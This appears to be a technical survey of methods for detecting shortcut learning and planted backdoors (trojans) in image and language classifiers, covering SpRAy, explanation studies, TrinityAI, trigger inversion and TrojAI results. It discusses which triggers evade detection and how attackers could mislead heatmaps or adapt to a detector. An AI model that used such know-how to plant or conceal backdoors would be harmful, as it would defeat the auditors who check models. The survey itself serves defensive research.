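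The tag probably formed two clusters because fitting portrait and landscape images to the same square grid puts the tag in different cells. An auditor who counts clusters may therefore count one strategy twice.

Two comparisons suggest the clusters came from the model's use of the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs themselves instead of the heatmaps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The same was true of the network's heatmaps for these photographs. The tag covers few pixels, so it hardly affects the similarity between two photographs, but it dominates a heatmap if the model relies on it. Horses ranked first among the 20 classes for the Fisher vector classifier, but fourth for the raw images and sixth for the network.

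Boats ranked second for the Fisher vector classifier, which recognized them mainly by the water around them. Given a picture of a shipwreck on land, it found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane".

Heatmaps can also correct a misleading comparison of test scores. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles, while the network's highlighted only the horses and the riders' knees. The test scores alone might suggest that both models used the hurdles, because both recognized horses more reliably in images that contained them.

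### A padding artifact that manual inspection missed

The neural network provided stronger evidence for SpRAy because the method found something new. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong with how the network classified aeroplanes. But SpRAy found large gaps among the eigenvalues for that class, and one small cluster of heatmaps had high scores along the top and bottom borders of the image.

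The network accepts only square inputs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had added these borders to each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this often produced plain blue strips above and below the picture, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane.

They tested this explanation by filling the space in other ways. On aeroplane images, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane", with random noise lowering it most and plain sky blue least. On images without aeroplanes, sky-blue padding raised the score. The effect was larger for about 3,800 landscape images, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for about 900 portrait images, which need it at the sides. One would expect this if the network had learned the cue from landscape photographs of the sky.

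The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes, so SpRAy had found a secondary cue. However, the raw aeroplane images also formed clusters, since some showed planes against blue sky and others showed them on the ground. Nobody could tell this ordinary variety from the padding artifact using the eigenvalues alone. Someone had to look at the heatmaps in the small cluster to see where the high scores were.

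### Ranking classes by how well their clusters separate

Reading eigenvalues by eye is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore added a score, τ, that ranks classes automatically. They take the coordinates that SpRAy gives each heatmap and divide the heatmaps into clusters in several ways, for example with different numbers of clusters. For each clustering C, Fisher discriminant analysis finds the directions in which the clusters lie furthest apart relative to the spread within them, and this gives a separability score R(C). The score for the class is the average:

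τ = (1/m) Σ R(C)

where m is the number of clusterings. To rank the clusters within a class, Anders and colleagues leave out one cluster at a time and recompute the score. The cluster whose removal lowers it most contributes most to the separation.

On ImageNet, this method led the researchers to pictures of garbage trucks with the same watermark and to stoles on mannequins, where the mannequin's head had high attributions. To check the ranking, they judged by eye whether 103 classes contained a suspicious artifact: the 20 with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 random ones. Within the top 20, classes with artifacts tended to have higher τ than those without (the AUROC was high). In the other two groups, τ was little better than guessing at identifying classes with artifacts, and even the bottom 20 included some artifacts. A low τ is therefore weak evidence that a class is clean.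 The check also depended on the researchers' judgment of what counts as an artifact.

The most separate cluster can be harmless. Of the 32 clusters for "swimming trunks", the top two showed valid examples of the garment, and the third showed bare male torsos, which the model treated as evidence of swimming trunks. This class separated best at an intermediate layer, where Anders and colleagues clustered attributions to internal features instead of pixels. Simple artifacts, such as a gray border and watermark on pictures of mountain bikes, separated best at the input.

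A test with known artifacts showed that SpRAy can miss a cue that a model uses. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks to recognize handwritten digits, coloring 20% of the examples of one digit for each network, a different digit each time. SpRAy's score was high for six of the ten digits. It was close to zero for the digit 8, although the network often mistook other digits for an 8 when they had the same color. The score was high for the digit 1, even though the color caused comparatively little confusion.

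They also compared a natural artifact with a backdoor by adding a small gray patch to images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. For the artifact, they put the patch on 25% of the airplane images. For the backdoor, they put it on 10% of all images and relabeled those images "airplane". They then applied spectral signatures, a method by Tran and colleagues that uses activations instead of attributions. It takes all images with one label, finds the direction in which their activations vary most, and scores each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The AUROC was 1.0 for the backdoor and about 0.5 for the natural artifact.

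Anders and colleagues explain this by how much the network relies on the patch. If a picture of a dog is labeled "airplane", the patch is the only feature that supports the label, so it must outweigh everything that looks like a dog. In a real picture of an airplane, the patch adds to other evidence for the label. A backdoor may therefore leave a stronger signal than a source tag. However, the researchers had the poisoned training set in this test, while an auditor may have no triggered images.

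### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They wanted to retrain models that rely on misleading cues, but most retraining methods need to know which images contain the cue. They therefore used SpRAy to label the images and compared its labels with the true ones.

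They used five datasets with two classes each:

- Squares consists of artificial images in which the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the misleading cue is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling consists of celebrity portraits with a watermark in the corner, and the cue is how opaque the watermark is.
- CelebA Blond uses portraits from the same collection to predict hair color, and the cue is gender.
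- Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases, and the cue is a difference in color between two hospitals.
- Follicles consists of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, and the cue is their size.

Delzer and Bender left the natural imbalance in Follicles unchanged. For each of the others, they made two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, one value of the cue appears in 98% of class A and 2% of class B. In the asymmetric version, class A is evenly divided, but one value appears in 2% of class B. The smallest groups therefore contain 10 images.

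The table gives results for four groups: class A with the first and second values of the cue, then class B with the same two values. A group's accuracy is the share of the images SpRAy put in it that belonged there.

| Dataset | True group sizes | Accuracy of SpRAy's groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 490 / 10 / 10 / 490 | 100 / 100 / 81.8 / 99.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 250 / 250 / 490 / 10 | 99.2 / 98.4 / 99.8 / 100 |
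| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 490 / 10 / 10 / 490 | 99.1 / 20.0 / 58.3 / 99.4 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 250 / 250 / 490 / 10 | no usable groups |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | as above | no usable groups |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 490 / 10 / 10 / 490 | none for class A / 72.7 / 99.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 250 / 250 / 490 / 10 | 71.3 / 64.5 / 99.8 / 81.8 |
| Follicles | natural imbalance | 87.3 / 76.1 / 63.4 / 96.5 |

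(One passage of the paper lists the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling as the failure, but its tables and later discussion give results for that version.)

SpRAy got its worst score, 20%, on a cluster that should have had 10 images. It put 30 images there, and only 6 of them belonged. This is still ten times better than picking images at random, but an auditor would find mostly false alarms in that cluster.

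Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy performs poorly with complex cues and with severe imbalance. Cue complexity seems to matter more. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, SpRAy put about 9 of the 10 rare images in class B in the right group. It did much worse in class A, where both groups had 250 images. On Squares, where the cue is simple, it found almost all the rare images.

For CelebA Blond, part of the explanation may be that the models had a weaker bias to detect. They were right on 38% to 41% of the images in their worst group, compared with 2% to 12% for Squares, so they probably relied less on gender than the Squares models relied on the background.

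The successes also required human help, because automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the heatmaps' coordinates in two dimensions, tried many settings, and drew the clusters by hand. They knew which cue they were looking for and doubt that someone without this knowledge could have obtained the same results.

SpRAy sometimes found other patterns instead. In the symmetric version of Camelyon17, a few images had a black bar across them, and these formed a more obvious cluster than the images with the rarer color. In CelebA Blond, the heatmaps often grouped by background color. The models may have used these patterns as cues, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this.

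### Why the source tag was easy to find

The source tag was easier to detect because it was on a fifth of the horse images, visible to a person, and usually in the same corner. A deliberate trigger may have none of these properties.

The similarity graph limits how rare a strategy can be and still form a completely separate cluster. Since each heatmap connects to its k nearest neighbors, a group of k or fewer heatmaps must have connections to other groups. In a class of 300 images, with k = 6, a completely separate cluster needs at least seven images, or just over 2% of the class. Smaller groups may still appear as outliers in a plot, but they cannot produce an extra zero eigenvalue.

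The trigger's visibility matters because a person has to interpret the clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues could read the text in the corner of a tagged photograph once they looked there. If the trigger were a faint pattern across the whole image, a cluster might still form, but the heatmaps would not show what the images in it had in common. An attacker could also make the heatmaps misleading. Anders and colleagues cite research in which manipulated models produced arbitrary attribution maps while their predictions stayed the same.

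A fixed trigger position helps because SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell. If a trigger can appear anywhere and each triggered heatmap has its entire score in one cell of the 20 × 20 grid, two such heatmaps overlap only 1 time in 400. A 5 × 5 grid raises this to 1 in 25, but makes a small trigger harder to distinguish from whatever else is in the cell. Attributions to internal features may avoid the problem if the same feature responds to the trigger wherever it appears.

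However, Delzer and Bender's results suggest that position is neither necessary nor sufficient for good clustering. Although the background in Squares fills most of the image, SpRAy grouped the images almost perfectly using attributions from an intermediate layer. SpRAy did poorly on CelebA Smiling, where the watermark was always in the same corner. Every portrait had the watermark and only its opacity varied, whereas only some horse photographs had the source tag. Delzer and Bender conclude that heatmaps must be consistent within each group and clearly different between groups. Their clearest heatmaps did not always produce the best clusters, so an auditor cannot tell from a few convincing heatmaps whether the method will work on the whole dataset.

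## Searching for an artifact the auditor does not know about

Spectral Relevance Analysis found the padding artifact in aeroplane pictures after manual inspection had missed it, but one success is little evidence of how often such a search would fail. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artifacts in image classifiers and tested three kinds of explanation. None reliably revealed an artifact to someone who did not know what to look for.

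### Models with planted artifacts

The classifiers had three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognizing ten dog breeds. For each task, Adebayo and colleagues added an artifact to the training images of one class, such as "pre-puberty". The artifact was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They counted the tag and stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible.

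To check that a model relied on an artifact, they took images that the model did not assign to the artifact's class, j, and added the artifact to them. The model's score was the share that moved into that class:

score = P(output is j with the artifact added | output is not j without it)

For example, if adding the tag to 200 such images makes the model label 180 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as reliant on an artifact if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artifact and class.

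### Missed artifacts and false alarms in heatmaps

They then computed heatmaps with four gradient-based methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which passes only positive signals backward). They compared the heatmaps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

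The table gives the range of average scores across the four methods. "True location" means a map that marks only the artifact.

| Heatmaps compared | Artifact | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model and true location, images with artifact | Tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| | Blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |
| Reliant and normal models, images without artifact | Tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
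| | Blur | 0.24–0.64 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.71 |
| Normal model and true location, images with artifact | Tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

The first comparison is for an auditor who already suspects the artifact and has images that contain it. The heatmaps usually pointed to the tag but not to the blur, so even an auditor who suspected the blur would get little help. (Another table in the paper's appendix gives much higher scores for blur on the bone-age task, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what seems to be the same comparison. The paper's conclusions follow the lower scores.)

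An auditor who doesn't know about the artifact may have only images without it. If the reliant model's heatmaps look normal on these images, the auditor has no sign of a problem. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did look normal. The evidence is clearest for guided backpropagation, where the similarity between the reliant and normal models' heatmaps was at least 0.64. For the other three methods, the similarity was weak, between 0.22 and 0.42, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. However, two normal models trained from different random weights might differ just as much, and an auditor would have no normal model for comparison.

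The last row shows the false alarms, where heatmaps for normal models highlighted the tag even though those models ignored it when choosing a label. On the dog images, plain gradients matched the tag's location slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). An auditor who saw the normal model's heatmap would probably conclude that the model relied on the tag.

Any method that compares attributions across inputs can produce false alarms. If a normal model's heatmaps highlight the source tag, the heatmaps of tagged images may form a cluster even though the tag has no effect on the output. This doesn't always happen, since the network that ignored the tag in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study did not produce separate clusters for the horse pictures. But an auditor who finds a cluster still has to add or remove the suspected artifact and see whether the output changes.

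### Concepts and influential training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a concept activation method. The auditor collects images that share a concept, such as "contains a hospital tag", and trains a linear classifier to separate the model's activations on these images from its activations on others. The classifier gives a direction in activation space, and TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to changes along that direction.

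When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV revealed the reliance, but it did not do so for blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. But an auditor has to think of a concept before testing it. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of reliant and normal models did not differ significantly.

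A related method, ACE, finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments and clustering the segments, which is close to comparing inputs without knowing the artifact. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for stripes or blur. Clustering cannot recover an artifact that segmentation has mixed with its surroundings.

The third kind of explanation ranks training examples by their influence on the model's loss for a test image. When the test image had the artifact, more of the top-ranked training images had it too, but to see this an auditor must again pick a test image with the artifact. A common quality check, the share of top-ranked examples in the same class as the test image, can also be misleading because this share went up when the model relied on the artifact. A model that recognizes pre-puberty X-rays only by their tag may therefore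 look especially consistent.

### What 200 people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some of the participants about possible artifacts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
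|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the reliant model only when they had been warned and saw TCAV results. Even without a warning, they rated it lower with any of the explanations (3) than with none (4). With heatmaps or TCAV, unwarned participants also rated it one point below the normal model, so they may have noticed that something was wrong.

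About a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, and specialists might do better. No participant had a tool that grouped heatmaps across a dataset, so the study shows the limits of inspecting explanations by hand but did not test whether clustering would have helped.

### Newer searches for unknown artifacts

More recent work has automated the comparison across inputs. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, looked for sounds that recur in the parts of recordings with the highest attributions. They trained sound classifiers on data in which one class always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Their method has four steps:

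1. Silence or add noise to short stretches of a recording and use the changes in output to estimate how important each 100-millisecond segment is.
2. Keep the most important 10% of the recording and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. Have a language model find up to five recurring concepts in the descriptions of 30 recordings per class, and keep those supported by at least three of the six audio models.

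Four of the five classifiers had learned to rely on the extra sound. For example, average recall for the sound of liquid fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on recordings without female speech. The method identified the extra sound for three of these classifiers. For the fourth, which relied on wind to recognize birds, it reported only a "continuous sound". The fifth classifier had not learned to associate dogs with clocks, and the method correctly reported no clock.

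This is better than what Adebayo and colleagues found, but the task was easier because the extra sound was in every training example of its class. A deliberate trigger may be in almost none of the auditor's data. Some of the other concepts the method reported would also have misled an auditor. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, it reported "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues traced the beep to music that their editing had cut off abruptly.

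*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) studies cues that people cannot see. The method ranks the regions of each image by attribution and takes each region's median rank across the test set. It then compares the audited model's ranking with that of a model trained to predict a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. A third model, trained on balanced data, provides a baseline. If the audited model relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex predictor's.

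This works even if a radiologist cannot see which features reveal a patient's sex, but the auditor must name the attribute in advance and have labels for it. The median, like an average, hides a trigger that affects only 1% of images.

An auditor can also search for candidate artifacts without attributions. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model proposes simple text patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. *UNMASK* keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label in two separate parts of the training data. Another language model then edits texts to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and *UNMASK* measures how the classifier's output changes.

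They applied this to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The edits confirmed that BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of ten candidate patterns, and that its successor RoBERTa relied on six. For sentiment classifiers, the edits confirmed none. Checking candidates by editing is therefore important, because many associations in the data have no effect on the model. However, the search can only find patterns common enough in the training data to pass a statistical test.

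Tests on larger language models also give little reason to prefer methods that look inside the model. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with planted behaviors that they do not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigating them did best with tools that only send prompts and read the replies, although tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether results on planted behaviors carry over to behaviors that arise naturally.

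### Locating a trigger in an image that contains it

Finding a trigger is easier if the auditor already has an input that contains it, but many attribution methods perform poorly even then. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) compares 16 methods on image classifiers with a planted patch as the trigger. The researchers first scored each heatmap by its average pixel-by-pixel difference from a mask with 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. By this measure, all but one method almost always did worse than a blank map.

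The researchers pointed out that a heatmap can be useful without covering the whole trigger. The measure also penalizes faint background scores heavily. If the patch covers 5% of the image, a blank map is off by 0.05 on average. A heatmap with 1 everywhere on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else is off by 0.095, so it scores worse than the blank map even though anyone looking at it would see the patch immediately.

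A later version of the test used the correlation between heatmap and mask, which would be 1 in this example. It dropped the blank map and kept the first test's other baseline, a simple edge detector, which highlights outlines and ignores the classifier. Across 100 images with the patch, only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one area of the image at a time and measures how much the output changes. Five other methods did modestly better than the baseline on average. The choice of measure in the first test therefore does not fully explain the poor results.

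In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested nine attribution methods, not including occlusion. They measured the share of trigger pixels that were among the pixels with the highest attributions. They also replaced the pixels with the highest attributions with pixels from a clean copy of the image and checked whether the backdoor still worked. Methods that score individual pixels generally did better than those that score coarse regions.

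More visible triggers were not easier to locate, perhaps because a model can learn an obvious trigger with little change to its weights. This can be consistent with the blur result because Yang and colleagues knew where each trigger was and scored the heatmaps by computer. A heatmap can mark a faint trigger correctly and still be no use to a person who sees only an ordinary patch of image there.

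They also found that results depended on whether they used signed or absolute attributions and whether they explained raw scores or probabilities. An auditor who compares inputs should therefore make the same choices for all of them, or differences in the attributions may come from the method.

Attribution methods can also highlight a patch that does nothing. In *Xplain*, Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a real trigger and a harmless decoy. The real trigger caused the planted error in 98.35% of cases and the decoy in 0.02%. When an image contained both, integrated gradients and three of its variants gave the decoy too much weight. Kumari and colleagues report that their method avoided this, though they judged the heatmaps by eye. Like the tag in Adebayo and colleagues' normal models, a decoy could produce a cluster of similar heatmaps without affecting the output.

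### Locating a trigger after an alert

Attribution works much better when another method has already picked out a suspicious input. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic et al., 2026) presents a detector for models that process both images and text. The detector learns from clean inputs how similar a model's activations usually are from one layer to the next, and flags inputs that depart from this pattern. The paper then uses attribution to find which word or token contributed most to the detector's score.

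On Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, the detector flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of clean ones. Attribution ranked the trigger token first in 499 of the triggered prompts, and removing the top-ranked token cleared the alert in 491. On BLIP, an image-retrieval model, the detector flagged 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs and about 10% of clean ones. Attribution identified the trigger word in 1,410 of the triggered inputs, including some that the detector had missed.

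The 499 of 500 result measures how well attribution locates triggers, which is different from discovering them. The detector had already used activations to discover that something was wrong, so attribution only had to choose among the tokens of one prompt. Attribution also explained the detector's score instead of the model's answer. Briglia and colleagues warn that they calibrated the detector for the backdoors they tested, and that an attacker who adapted to it could weaken the signal.

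If 1 prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, the Qwen3-VL detector would still raise about 26 false alarms for every real one. Comparing attributions across the flagged prompts might help separate the real alarms from the false ones. Attributions should repeatedly highlight the same token in real alarms, but may highlight many different tokens in false ones. Briglia and colleagues did not test this, and a common word could recur by chance, so an auditor would need to add the suspected token to clean prompts and see whether the model's behavior changes.

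## Screening trojaned image classifiers with clean inputs only

An auditor who has no triggered input can still look for side effects of a backdoor on clean ones. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) introduces TrinityAI, a tool that tests whether an image classifier as a whole is trojaned. It needs the classifier's weights and a few correctly labeled clean images, but no training data or knowledge of the trigger.

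TrinityAI uses average attributions rather than their spread. It treats as suspicious any neuron that consistently pushes clean images toward the same wrong class, even if the neuron's attribution hardly varies between images.

### Attributions to classes the model did not choose

Attributions usually explain the class a model predicted. Sikka and colleagues instead compute counterfactual attributions, which measure how much each neuron contributed to the score of a class the model did not predict. For a stop sign that the model labels correctly, they might compute each neuron's contribution to the "speed limit" score. If a trigger works by exciting a few neurons that raise this score, those neurons may raise it slightly even without the trigger.

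The method has five steps:

1. Choose a class k. For each clean image, compute the attribution of every neuron in the second-to-last layer to the score for k, using integrated gradients or the neuron's gradient times its activation.
2. Average each neuron's attributions over the n clean images, αₖ(z) = (1/n) Σ Attr(f(xᵢ), k, z), and rank the neurons by this average.
3. Excite the neurons in order of rank, setting each to twice the highest activation in the layer, and track the model's accuracy on the clean images as their number grows.
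4. Repeat this for every class, which gives one accuracy curve per class.
5. Give the curves to a second classifier, trained on models with and without backdoors. It summarizes the shape of each curve and keeps the highest value of each summary feature across the classes, so the number and order of the classes do not matter.

Any model fails if enough of its neurons are stuck at high values, so the useful signal is how quickly accuracy falls as the number of stuck neurons grows. If the model has a backdoor and k is its target class, a few stuck neurons should be enough to make accuracy collapse, whereas a clean model's accuracy should fall more gradually.

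A neuron's rank depends on both its weight and its activation on clean images. Suppose the last layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so a neuron's attribution to a raw class score is its weight times its activation. In an example with invented numbers, an ordinary neuron with weight 0.5 and an average activation of 1 on clean images has an average attribution of 0.5. A trigger neuron with weight 3 and an average activation of 0.4 has an average attribution of 1.2, so it ranks higher. But if the trigger neuron's activation were always 0 on clean images, its attribution would also be 0 and it would rank below the ordinary neuron.

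The method therefore works only if trigger neurons are also active on clean images. Sikka and colleagues argue that they are, because these neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. In one backdoored model, neurons with high attributions to the target class on triggered images also had high attributions to it on clean images. Heatmaps for one of these neurons highlighted both the trigger and ordinary parts of the images. This is direct evidence from only one model, so most of the support for the claim comes from the detector's performance.

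Averaging hides rare triggered inputs, but it suits TrinityAI because the weak effect this method is meant to detect should be present on many clean images. Variance could miss that effect. For example, if the trigger neuron had an attribution of exactly 1.2 on every clean image, its variance would be zero.

### Why a trigger might use only a few neurons

Sikka and colleagues assume that the trigger still works after small changes, since a sticker on a real stop sign will appear in different light and at different angles. They argue that training for this robustness concentrates the trigger in a few neurons.

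Their proof considers two classes, c = +1 and c = −1, and a last layer with activations zᵢ and weights wᵢ, which they treat as the attributions. The model is right if c Σwᵢzᵢ is positive. A worst-case disturbance that shifts every activation by up to δ lowers this sum by δ Σ|wᵢ|, so robust training penalizes large weights. For a group of trigger neurons, the expected change in the size of the weights has an upper limit that depends on γ − δ, where

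γ = c Σwᵢzᵢ / Σ|wᵢ|

is the support that the group gives to the intended output per unit of weight. If γ is less than δ, the weights shrink. For example, with δ = 0.5, a group with γ = 0.3 loses weight while a group with γ = 0.8 can keep it. As δ grows, fewer neurons are strong enough to survive.

This argument does not show that the surviving neurons are active on clean images, which the method also requires. It is also not specific to triggers, because robust training should concentrate a model's ordinary features in the same way, so a robustly trained clean model might look backdoored. Finally, the argument does not apply to fragile triggers, which may be enough for an attacker who can submit exact digital images.

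### Results on about 4,000 models

Sikka and colleagues tested TrinityAI on four sets of models, half of them backdoored. Triggered-MNIST contains small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The other three sets come from the first rounds of the TrojAI program and contain traffic-sign classifiers:

- In round 1, every model has five classes, the triggers are colored polygons, and a trigger works on images of every class.
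- In round 2, models have between 5 and 25 classes and 23 different architectures. Triggers can also be Instagram-style filters over the whole image, and may work on only one or two classes.
- Round 3 is similar to round 2, but its models went through adversarial training, which makes them resist small malicious changes to an image.

The table compares TrinityAI with two methods that search for inputs the model misclassifies. Cassandra looks for a single noise pattern that causes errors on many clean images, then trains a classifier on the patterns from many models. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small patch.

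| Test set | Models | AUROC of TrinityAI | AUROC of Cassandra | AUROC of Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered-MNIST | 810 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 1,104 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 1,008 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Sikka and colleagues claim consistent gains of 10% over earlier methods, but the table does not show such gains over Cassandra. TrinityAI was clearly better than Cassandra only in round 2. Cassandra did slightly better on Triggered-MNIST, and the differences in rounds 1 and 3 are smaller than the variation between test splits. Cassandra's code was not public, so Sikka and colleagues had to write their own version.

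Triggered-MNIST also suited TrinityAI's assumptions. The researchers discarded backdoored models whose trigger worked on less than 90% of validation images, so only reliable triggers remained.

TrinityAI's need for labeled models may be a greater practical problem than its need for clean images. In round 2, the researchers trained its final classifier on 80% of the models, or about 880 networks. An auditor with one unfamiliar model would have to build a comparable collection or hope that a classifier trained on other models works on this one.

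### The most conditional backdoors

Sikka and colleagues also divided the round 2 models by type of backdoor. For this analysis they used a slightly weaker version of TrinityAI, which had an AUROC of 0.73 across the whole round. A source class is a class whose images the model mislabels when the trigger is present.

| Backdoored models in the subset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One source class | 0.55 |
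| Two source classes | 0.63 |
| All classes are source classes | 0.95 |
| Polygon trigger | 0.83 |
| Filter trigger | 0.65 |
| At least 29% of training data triggered | 0.78 |
| Less than 29% of training data triggered | 0.62 |

Each comparison fixes one factor and lets the others vary, so a difference attributed to one factor may partly come from the others. Even so, performance differed sharply with the number of source classes. TrinityAI was very good when the trigger worked on every class but barely better than guessing when it worked on only one.

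A backdoor with one source class is the most conditional kind in the test, because it needs both the trigger and an image from that class. Sikka and colleagues say that the shortcut in the network becomes more visible when more classes are poisoned. Averaging attributions across clean images may partly explain this. Suppose a trigger neuron has an attribution of 1.2 toward the target class on stop signs and 0 on all other signs. If stop signs are a tenth of the clean images, the neuron's average is 0.12, and an ordinary neuron with an average of 0.5 ranks above it.

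The accuracy curve may also be less informative when the trigger affects only stop signs. If exciting the neuron has the same effect as the trigger, accuracy then falls by at most 10 percentage points. If the trigger works on all ten classes, accuracy can fall to 10%, because the model gives every image the same label.

Attribution spread might help in this case. The neuron's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.36 across the clean images, and a separate average for stop signs would recover the full 1.2. But many ordinary neurons also respond to only a few kinds of sign and would show a similar spread. Sikka and colleagues did not test either statistic.

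They attribute the weaker result for filters to the filter changing the whole image, which makes the responsible neurons harder to isolate. Detectors in general do not perform worse on filters. Reese and colleagues analyzed 96 detectors from six teams in TrojAI's September 2022 round and found that detection accuracy was more than 20% lower for backdoored models without a filter trigger. They suggest that small local changes are harder to detect than changes to the whole image.

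### Later TrojAI results

Trigger inversion, which works backward to find the trigger, soon scored higher than TrinityAI on the same rounds. Reese and colleagues list AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92 for Purdue University's detectors in rounds 2 and 3. SRI International, where TrinityAI was developed, reached 0.88 and 0.91 with trigger inversion. These scores may come from different test models than TrinityAI's 0.75 and 0.72, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

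Attributions on clean inputs remained useful for some other kinds of models. In one TrojAI round, the models were reinforcement-learning agents that had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. SRI computed how small changes to each part of an agent's observation would affect its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In the report's example, a clean agent had negative attributions that kept it away from the lava, and a backdoored agent had none. A classifier using these attributions reached an AUROC of 0.99, and 0.98 in a later round with new environments, without any tuning.

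That classifier received the attributions for a set of clean situations together, in no particular order. It could therefore have used the spread of the attributions as well as their average, but the published scores do not separate the effects of the two.

However, the program's detectors often failed to generalize. SRI's detectors for round 4, for example, did well on that round's models but not on those from rounds 2 and 3. A high score on one collection of models is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

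### Recovering a trigger from an image classifier

If trigger inversion succeeds, the auditor obtains what methods based on attribution spread lack, a way to make triggered inputs. Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, show how this can work. For each class k, they look for a pattern T and a mask M, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Adding the pattern to a clean image a gives

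a′ = (1 − M) × a + M × T

and they choose M and T to minimize

loss(k, f(a′)) + λ Σ|M|

over the available clean images. The first term is small if the model assigns the altered images to class k, and the second is small if the mask covers little of the image. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to its target class, so the mask for that class should be unusually small.

They then add the recovered trigger to clean images and use Shapley values to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the backdoor's success. Removing the neurons with the highest values, about 1% of the total, lowered the trigger's success rate to 0.4% on one set of traffic signs, while accuracy fell by only 0.1%. They needed only one clean image per class. The Shapley values measure each neuron's contribution to the success rate over all the images together, so the experiment did not test whether attributions differ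 between inputs.

An auditor could use the same altered images to measure attribution spread. In the toy backdoor f = x(1 − 2t), adding the recovered trigger to half of the inputs would raise the variance of the slope in x to 1, however rare the trigger is in ordinary data. It would be better still to compare each image with and without the trigger, because the rest of the image stays the same and ordinary context cannot explain a change in the attributions.

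This comparison depends on how accurately inversion recovers the trigger. Sikka and colleagues note that inversion can produce patterns that differ from the planted trigger, and such patterns might affect the model differently. Inversion can also find weaknesses in clean models. Reese and colleagues report that some patches change more than half of the labels in clean object-detection models.

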